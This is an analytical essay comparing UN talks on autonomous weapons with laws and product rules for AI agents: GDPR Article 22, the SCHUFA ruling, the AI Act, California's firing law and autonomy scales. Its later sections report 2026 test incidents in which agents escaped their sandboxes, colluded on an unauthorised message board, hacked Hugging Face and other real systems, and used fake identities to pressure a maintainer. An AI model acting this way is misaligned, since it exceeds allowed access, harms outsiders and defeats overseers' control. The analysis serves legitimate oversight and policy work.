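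The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The conference's Swiss president said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

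At the UN, to "elaborate" an instrument can mean to write a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a treaty in 2024. But that committee's task was to write a convention from the start. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the Geneva group will develop an instrument and then recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Since the 2023 mandate, the group has moved from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. That is a small step for three years of work, and any party can still block a recommendation that the instrument be binding.

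Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She admitted that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate", and Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks.

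The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated the proposals it had made in 2021. It also urged states to find a way to act on the October vote for negotiations in the General Assembly, where a single objection could not stop talks from starting. Russia, however, insists that dealing with these weapons outside the convention would be counterproductive.

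## Rules for software and AI agents that name decisions needing a person

While governments in Geneva debated autonomous weapons, lawmakers elsewhere were writing rules for software that scores borrowers, flags employees for dismissal or runs errands on the internet. They had much the same choice among three kinds of rule. A rule can rate systems by risk and demand more of the riskier ones. It can name a function, meaning a decision that software may not make without a person. Or it can limit the use, meaning who relies on the software and in what circumstances. The European Union named a function in 2016, and its highest court later had to decide what counted as performing it.

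### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them just as seriously. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the text, which allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the safeguards may include a right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

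This rule is about a function, so it applies to a simple formula as much as to a neural network, and nobody has to measure how clever the software is. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer Helbing connects the rule with human dignity because it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. The ICRC makes a similar moral argument about weapons.

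The word "solely" is the weak point, because a bank can say that a person decided even if an employee presses "refuse" whenever a score is low. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument about the scores it calculates for lenders, which estimate how likely people are to repay. After one lender turned down an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weighting secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

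OQ took the dispute to a court in Wiesbaden, which in October 2021 asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) for a ruling. The question was whether a credit score could itself be a decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusing credit.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the CJEU noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It also saw a gap in protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not decided anything,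 and the lender could not explain a formula it had never seen.

The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. But Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the agency as well as the lender.

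The CJEU regulates a function but identifies it by how people use the software. The same score is a decision if a lender nearly always follows it, and only information if the lender weighs it against other evidence. SCHUFA therefore has to answer for the habits of lenders it doesn't control. The test suits credit better than it would suit weapons, because lenders handle thousands of similar applications and a regulator can count the refusals. Even then, a lender that refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores may not be deferring to the score, because careful staff might have refused most of them anyway. A regulator would learn more by comparing these refusals with the decisions staff make without seeing the score.

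Britain has since rewritten its version of the rule. Under the new provision, headed *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This covers decisions where an employee only presses a button, but it leaves room for an argument over "meaningful" similar to the one the Geneva delegates have had about weapons.

### Article 14: software that people can oversee

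The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, such as sorting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or examining asylum claims. Under Article 14, which does not yet apply, the makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

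A design rule can't stop a tired reviewer from approving everything, even if the maker supplies a clear screen and a working stop button. A separate article therefore requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies which decisions those people must make themselves.

The one exception covers remote biometric systems, such as face-recognition cameras. If such a system identifies someone, its users may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is the part of Article 14 closest to the ICRC's approach, because it specifies which step needs a person and how many people it needs. But the EU or a member state can lift the requirement for police, migration and border work if it considers it disproportionate, and the authorities that do this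 work are the most likely to run such cameras.

### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on the use of automated decision systems to fire or discipline workers. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying *solely* on such a system for these decisions. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a person corroborate the result, and may not use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

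In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag as grounds for dismissal.

The two tiers close the loophole of nominal approval, which the Geneva text leaves open. If a manager glances at the flag and signs, the employer moves at most from the "solely" tier to the "primarily" tier, where the duty to corroborate begins. The law also specifies what a reviewer should consult, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files or witness interviews. The law of war does not specify this for someone approving a target.

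The law does not define "primarily relies", though, so an employer can claim that the software's output was only one factor among several. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as requiring "independent corroboration", but the law lets the reviewer use the same data as the software. A reviewer who only reread the timecards would find the same absences and confirm the mistake.

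Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes his complaint that it imposed notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) reports that the vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments. Newsom, then, signed the new law partly because it names fewer decisions. It regulates a function, and its strictness depends on how heavily the employer uses the software. A second law signed that day takes the same approach in medicine. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that it bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

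### Confirmations in agent products

Unlike a credit score, which answers a single question, an AI agent carries out long series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Its developer has to decide beforehand which actions need the user's consent.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, requires the user to approve each action by default, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), although users can switch to automatic approval. OpenAI required approval for fewer actions in Operator, a web-browsing agent it launched in January 2025. OpenAI said in its announcement that Operator should ask before completing a significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email, and should hand control to the user for passwords and payment details.

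Both rules concern functions, and the companies that wrote them can change them in a software update. The selective version saves users many clicks, but it works only if the software can detect which actions are significant. An order page is easy to detect, but deleting a file looks the same whether or not another copy exists.

Some products also limit what an agent can reach. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the engineer Addy Osmani lists sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer, among the features of OpenAI's Codex. He also describes agents that work through a queue of tasks while a person steps in only when something fails.

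### Three proposals from 2025

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, February 2025) ranks agents by how much control the AI model has over how a program runs. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model writes. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, picks a tool and its inputs, and decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the top level, it writes new code and runs it. The four researchers, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, wanted developers to stop short of that level.

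They drew on product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports to list 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and considered how each is affected as agents gain control. Some benefits grow, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. Their best argument is that an agent that writes its own code can cause security breaches its developers did not foresee. At the lower levels, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for instance. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

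The analysis sorts risks without measuring them, and the top level of its scale is not clearly defined. In the scale itself, a fully autonomous agent "creates & executes new code", which Claude Code does routinely. Elsewhere the definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", so whether Claude Code qualifies depends on the limits placed on it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

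Mitchell and colleagues end with an incident from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a strong argument for keeping a person in one particular function, the decision to launch, but their scale doesn't include that decision or any other.

Two months later, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed four ratings instead of one in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Autonomy is rated from 0 to 5, following the scale for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how far the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. The other two ratings cover the complexity of the goals it can pursue and the range of tasks it can do.

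| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can only affect a game. A single scale would hide this difference, much as a drone's average autonomy level hides who fires its missiles. A system's profile also depends on how people deploy it, since new tools can change the profile while the underlying model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent is contained, reliably aligned with people's aims and limited in what it can do.

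They present the AI Act as an example of rating a system's overall risk, and argue that regulators could set better-fitting safeguards by looking at these properties separately. However, at level 3 of the autonomy rating, an agent does most tasks alone but relies on people for "critical determinations", which the scale still leaves undefined.

The third proposal describes the user instead of the machine. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five user roles and illustrates them with a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

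1. Operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent helps when asked.
2. Collaborator: the two divide the work, and the user can take over at any point.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice, but the user can no longer edit its work directly.
4. Approver: the agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent to a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

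Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as the developer's choice, because the same model with the same tools can work at any of the five levels. They suggest that an independent body certify the highest level an agent may operate at in a given setting, and that developers renew the certificate if they add a tool. This would regulate the system together with its use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, has adopted the five levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's.

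At the approver level, the scheme also needs a list of functions, because somebody has to specify which actions require consent. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent would recognise those actions and how to keep users from rubber-stamping them. They also criticise safety policies that treat an agent as less dangerous when a user must click to approve its actions, because the risk is about the same if the user always clicks.

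The proposed test is flawed because it measures an agent's competence more than its design. Evaluators first let the agent work alone, then add help until it passes, and assign its autonomy level from the help it needed. A developer could design a poor agent to work unsupervised, and it would get a low level because it fails without help, even though nobody would be watching when it made mistakes in use.

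A hypothetical agent illustrates which decisions each scheme covers. It handles a small firm's invoices by reading emails, matching invoices to orders and paying suppliers.

| Version of the agent | Mitchell and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Feng and colleagues | Rule that a person approves every payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the owner before each payment | Multi-step agent | 3 | Approver | Complies |
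| Pays without asking | Multi-step agent | 4 or 5 | Observer | Breaks the rule |
| Asks before each payment, but writes and runs its own code without set limits | Fully autonomous | 3 | Approver | Complies, unless its code can pay by another route |

The change from asking to not asking would worry the owner most, but it doesn't affect the rating on Mitchell and colleagues' scale. The other two schemes reflect that change but don't account for the unlimited code. The payment rule is the simplest and catches the second version. For the third version, it works only as well as the barrier between the agent and the bank account, so Mitchell and colleagues' concern about code matters even to someone who prefers rules about functions.

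### How people supervise agents in practice

Whether confirmations work depends on what users do with them. In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of agent use from two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent) made through its public programming interface. The calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link them into whole sessions. The second was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow work from start to finish, though nearly all of that work is programming. Claude did much of the classifying, such as judging whether a person was involved, because privacy rules kept staff from reading the data.

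The median Claude Code turn, the stretch of work between one human message and the next stop, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it.

Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings.

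Only some of the interruptions are corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32%, and stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If those shares hold for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in roughly 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many mistakes they miss. Measuring that would require planting errors in the agent's work, as with software that recommends targets.

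Anthropic estimated that 80% of the sampled tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible.

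Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action, a habit experienced users abandon anyway. It describes autonomy as depending on the model, the user and the product's design, so its advice concerns how agents are used. The company sells agents and gains if customers let them run, but its advice against blanket approval is sensible. In a later study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and few people could read every request carefully for that long.

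The figures also support an option between requiring approval for every action and general monitoring. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, requiring a person to approve only those would stop the agent about once in 125 actions. Someone could read each request at that rate, provided the software can identify irreversible actions before taking them.

### A contract about selecting and engaging targets

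Anthropic also supplies the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. On 21 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's contract barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. Semafor's *Anthropic holds firm in DoD face-off over military AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened to cancel $200 million in deals and label the company a "supply chain risk". *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) reported that officials also threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force Anthropic to comply.

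Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", the same two functions as in the Pentagon's own directive. He called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, but said that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He based his objection to surveillance on democratic values, so better technology would end only the restriction on weapons. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Amodei told CBS News that the two restrictions left about 98 to 99 percent of potential uses open.

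According to Amodei, the department would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use". There is a fair case for this, since a supplier has no mandate from voters to decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the department. But the condition would have covered autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 permits those that pass senior review.

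Anthropic's clause identifies the use it restricts by two functions, selecting and engaging targets. The model may not run a weapon that does both on its own, but it may help with intelligence, planning and cyber operations. The definition covers only weapons that take people out of the loop *entirely*, so a weapon that needed a single nominal approval from a person would fall outside it.

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the deadline, and reportedly used Claude to rank targets. The military says people made the final decisions. If so, neither of Amodei's two exceptions covers that work. Fortune had also described a ban on "lethal" or "kinetic" applications, which might have covered it, but Amodei's statement does not mention that ban.

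## Where the comparison between weapons and general-purpose agents holds and fails

Anthropic's contract used two functions from weapons policy to restrict a general-purpose model. Other parts of the Geneva approach can help with agents that have no connection to weapons, but some depend on features of weapons that software doesn't share.

Suppose an agent looks after a small online shop, answering customers, repairing the website, ordering stock and paying suppliers. The owner has given it an email account, a browser, access to the shop's code and a company card. She sets goals in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps.

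### Define widely, then sort

The definition in paragraph 25 of the Geneva text covers a ship's defence gun without banning it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the paragraph as the foundation of every later provision, so a weapon left out of it would also fall outside the rules on testing and human judgement. A wide definition is easier to accept when it does not by itself ban the weapons it covers.

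A law on agents could likewise cover any software that acts on outside systems without a person approving each action, but put heavy duties on only some of it. The law would cover the shop's agent whether its maker called it an assistant, a workflow or an automation. But it would also cover a bank's standing orders and the program that emails receipts. The ICRC's definition covers dozens of types of weapon, whereas a software definition this wide would cover an enormous number of ordinary programs.

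The lesson therefore holds only if the basic duties are very light, such as keeping a log and naming a responsible person. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2025 partly because it burdened harmless tools. The GGE on LAWS left room in its December 2025 draft to exclude some types of system later, but a software law would probably need exclusions from the start.

### Test what the agent can do

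The chair of the Geneva group said that a weapon should be judged by its capability, not its designer's purpose. This is a good way to judge agents too, since a "customer service assistant" with a company card can buy things regardless of its product description.

A general-purpose agent can attempt almost anything a person can do at a computer, so a test of capability alone would put nearly all such agents in one class. A more useful test is what an agent can do with its current accounts, permissions and network connections. If the owner takes away its payment card, for example, the same model can no longer pay anyone directly.

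Someone has to test those connections, because the people in charge may be wrong about them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which the company told its models, in their prompts, that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left them with access, and neither Anthropic nor the firm that ran the tests knew.

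### Ask who chose the particular object

Paragraph 25 excludes a weapon if people have determined the specific target. For an agent, the equivalent question is who chose the supplier, file or customer it acts on. An agent told to "pay invoice 4471" has no invoice to choose, but one told to "pay whatever is due this week" must decide which invoices qualify, and could include a forged one that arrived that morning. A rule could let the agent pay invoice 4471 without asking again but require it to ask before paying an invoice it had picked itself.

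Having people choose the target works only if they identify it precisely, and a name may not be enough. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional company that the model was meant to attack shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model had difficulty reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company instead.

The question also leaves out the content of an action, which matters less for weapons. A missile does much the same thing to whatever it hits, so choosing the target determines most of what happens next. An agent can email the right customer and still include the wrong information, such as another customer's address. A person therefore has to decide what the agent does as well as what it acts on before it is safe to skip the check.

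### Limit time, place and kinds of target

The December draft asked states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also said a weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without a person. Each of these limits has a counterpart for the shop's agent.

| Limit on a weapon | Counterpart for the shop's agent |
| --- | --- |
| Types of target | It may pay only suppliers already on the shop's books |
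| Duration | Its access to the card ends at 6 p.m. |
| Area | It can reach the shop's servers and a list of approved websites |
| Number of engagements | It may make five payments a day, up to £1,000 in total |
| No change of mission without a person | It cannot add suppliers or raise its own limits |
| Timely deactivation | The owner can stop the program and cancel its passwords |

This lesson probably transfers best of the five. The owner can set most of these limits through her bank and hosting company, without anyone first having to agree on what autonomy means.

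Running time is a worse measure of possible damage for software than for weapons, though. A munition that searches for an hour encounters only the traffic that passes during that hour. An agent can do a day's work in minutes, and its owner can run many copies at once. In one test, an Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the one it was meant to attack. A cap on the number or total value of actions is a better guide to that damage than a cap on hours. An agent's actions can also take effect after it stops running, since an email it schedules at five o'clock may go out at midnight.

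### The names of functions decide what a rule covers

Delegates in Geneva argued about "identify" because its meaning determined whether the text covered the Harpy. Ordinary words cause the same trouble in software.

Suppose the shop's agent takes 200 actions in a day, most of them harmless, such as reading files and running tests. Four are payments, and two use a tool called "deploy" to publish a new version of the website. The owner has told the software to ask her before any payment or use of that tool, so she gets six requests, covering 3% of the day's actions.

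The agent also merges ten changes into the main copy of the shop's code that day. Whoever built the website set it to publish new code automatically after every merge, so customers see 12 new versions of the site, two of which the owner has approved. The rule named one tool and the same effect came about through another, so the agent has not evaded anything.

A rule that named the effect, "anything that puts new code in front of customers", would have produced 16 requests (4 + 2 + 10), or 8% of the actions. The table assumes each request takes two minutes to read.

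| The owner must approve | Requests | Reading time | New versions she approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every action | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 12 of 12 |
| Payments and use of the "deploy" tool | 6 | 12 minutes | 2 of 12 |
| Payments and anything that puts new code live | 16 | 32 minutes | 12 of 12 |

Naming the effect is clearly better here, and ten extra requests are a small burden. But somebody has to trace what each tool sets off, and the person who arranged the automatic deployments may have left years ago. The owner could also hold the ten merges and release them together, which would cut the requests to seven. She would then have to check ten changes in one request, and if the site broke, she would have more trouble finding which change caused it.

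The boundaries of an effect can be unclear too. If the agent changes a price in the shop's database, customers see something new although no code has changed. The owner might care more about that than about a typo fix released as a new version of the code.

### Functions that nobody listed

For weapons, three verbs cover most of what worries governments, and the list changes slowly. The list for a general-purpose agent has no natural end, because its abilities can be combined. The shop's agent needs to read customer records and open web pages, and with both abilities it could copy the records to a stranger's website. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, and nobody will review them all.

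The list can also grow during a task. An agent that writes code can make itself a new tool, and one that finds a password gains the access that comes with it. Under the December draft, states were to review significant changes to a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A reviewer can examine a munition when its makers change it in a workshop, but an agent can acquire a new function while its owner is asleep.

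In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported that agents under test had reached systems outside the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents whose task was to break into software that the company had supplied. They could run code on isolated virtual computers and download software packages through a server inside the company. They were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they got online and exchanged messages. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took credentials and some private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

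OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research spend six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the extent of the break-in from the investigation, so the description of the damage above is OpenAI's own.

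OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. The models' task was to find hidden information on a simulated network, but they also had an internet connection that nobody knew about. In the runs against the company with the shared name, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third, unreleased model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

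The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

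None of the tools in these tests would have looked alarming on a list, because programming agents routinely run code, download packages and use the internet. The attacks on outsiders came from how the agents combined these functions and, in OpenAI's case, also from how they pooled their work. OpenAI thinks the agents achieved much more by doing so than any one of them could have alone.

The OpenAI incident also shows where the comparison with weapons is weakest. A commander who limits a munition's search area does not expect the munition to try to remove the limit. OpenAI's agents did something like that for days, so a limit on an agent has to withstand the agent's own attempts to remove it as well as mistakes.

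The other two cases provide less evidence about agents getting past barriers, because Anthropic had left the connection open by accident and AISI had opened it deliberately. A firm limit on which systems the agents could reach would probably have prevented most of what happened, and Anthropic says a prompt stating clearly what was in scope might have been enough in its tests. All three organisations had also asked models with reduced safeguards to hack, so the incidents do not show how often an agent that runs a shop would do anything similar.

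### One body of law or many

International humanitarian law governs every attack with an autonomous weapon in war, and even lawyers who disagree about when an attack begins are arguing about the same few rules.

An agent's actions in a single day may fall under several unrelated bodies of law. Contract and banking law apply when the shop's agent pays a supplier, data protection law when it emails a customer, and discrimination law when it sorts job applications. The owner has no single test for whether all 200 actions were lawful, and the person best placed to approve a payment may be a poor judge of a dismissal.

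Lawmakers who regulate particular decisions do not need to agree on what an agent is. Article 22 of the GDPR and California's law on firing do not define one, and a banking regulator could also leave the term undefined when it writes rules for payments. The Geneva talks on weapons do not have this option, because their mandate requires governments to say which weapons they are discussing.

British and American laws against hacking are hard to apply to an action that nobody ordered, because they generally require that a person intended the unauthorised access. As far as the three reports show, no person intended the access they describe.

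The December draft of the weapons text prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. A similar duty on whoever launches a general-purpose agent would not depend on intent. Applied strictly, it would rule out most such agents, because nobody can anticipate everything they might do. The duty would have to cover only serious harm, which would make it close to ordinary negligence, a standard courts already know how to apply.

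### When approvals become automatic

The usual objection to approval rules is that people stop reading the requests. The experiments on automation bias support this, as do Anthropic's figures showing that programmers switch to automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Rules on weapons face the same problem, but the shop's agent produces far more requests than a ship's gun does.

The objection is strongest against requiring approval for every action. Suppose the agent makes one harmful mistake a day, and there is an 80% chance that it is among the 16 actions on the owner's list. If she reads those 16 requests carefully and catches 90% of the mistakes among them, she stops 72% of all harmful mistakes (0.8 × 0.9). Reviewing all 200 actions would show her every mistake, but she would have to catch more than 72% of them to do better than with the short list. If she caught only 30%,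 she would stop far fewer mistakes, and the reviewing would take her nearly seven hours. These percentages are invented, and the real ones would depend on the person and the task.

So the objection is a reason to keep the list short. A person can read six requests a day, and probably 16. A regulator might still want to know whether anyone was reading them. As with the lenders' refusals in the SCHUFA case, a high rate of agreement with the software would prove little, because a good agent rarely makes a request that should be refused.

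Agents pose a further problem because, unlike weapons, they can write the request for approval and argue for it. In AISI's test, the agent invented people to argue for its code. The maintainer who rejected the code was an outsider protecting a public project, and so had more reason to be suspicious than an owner would have with her own agent. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

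That may overstate the danger for ordinary use, since Greenblatt found that OpenAI's agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, the owner should see a payment's details from a source the agent cannot edit. Her bank can show her the payee and the amount, and the agent's description, "routine supplier invoice", adds little to that.

The software also has to make sure that an approval comes from a person. According to OpenAI, during the Hugging Face attack one agent hesitated to run code without authorisation, and another agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

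### The case for judging the whole agent

Published autonomy levels rate an agent as a whole, and the 2026 incidents support that approach better than the evidence available when the levels were published. Models with the same functions behaved differently in those incidents, so functions are not all that matters.

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, about 3%, and five other models took none in 44 runs combined. The numbers are small, and the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Still, rating the seven models only by their tools would have given them all the same rating. Anthropic's three models also behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation,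 and the newest model stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

OpenAI's explanations also concern behaviour rather than functions: cheating on tasks, persistence when a task seems impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them (about 22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks seem to have brought out the worst behaviour, though agents also spend more effort on hard tasks and so have more time to go wrong.

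According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine not only permissions but also which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

All this is a strong case for assessing the whole system before use, including the model, its tools, its safeguards and the kind of work it will be given, but a weaker case for a single rating. The same model might behave well in the shop and badly on an impossible task, so a rating from one setting may mislead in another. A rating also doesn't show which of the day's 200 actions should wait for the owner, and even an agent with an excellent record can pay a forged invoice.

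Weapons law requires both a review of each new weapon before states field it and a commander's judgement of each attack. The July draft of the Geneva text, as the ICRC describes it, required testing in realistic and variable surroundings as well as human judgement and control in use. Similarly, a company can assess the whole system to decide whether an agent may use the company card, and use a short list of effects to decide which payments need a person's approval.

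The harder part is monitoring the agent between those two points, when it combines tools that nobody thought to list. OpenAI (2026) states in its technical report that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe, but the tests ran with fewer safeguards. The independent investigators did not examine safeguards, so the claim comes only from the company. Detection would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent first got online on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack.
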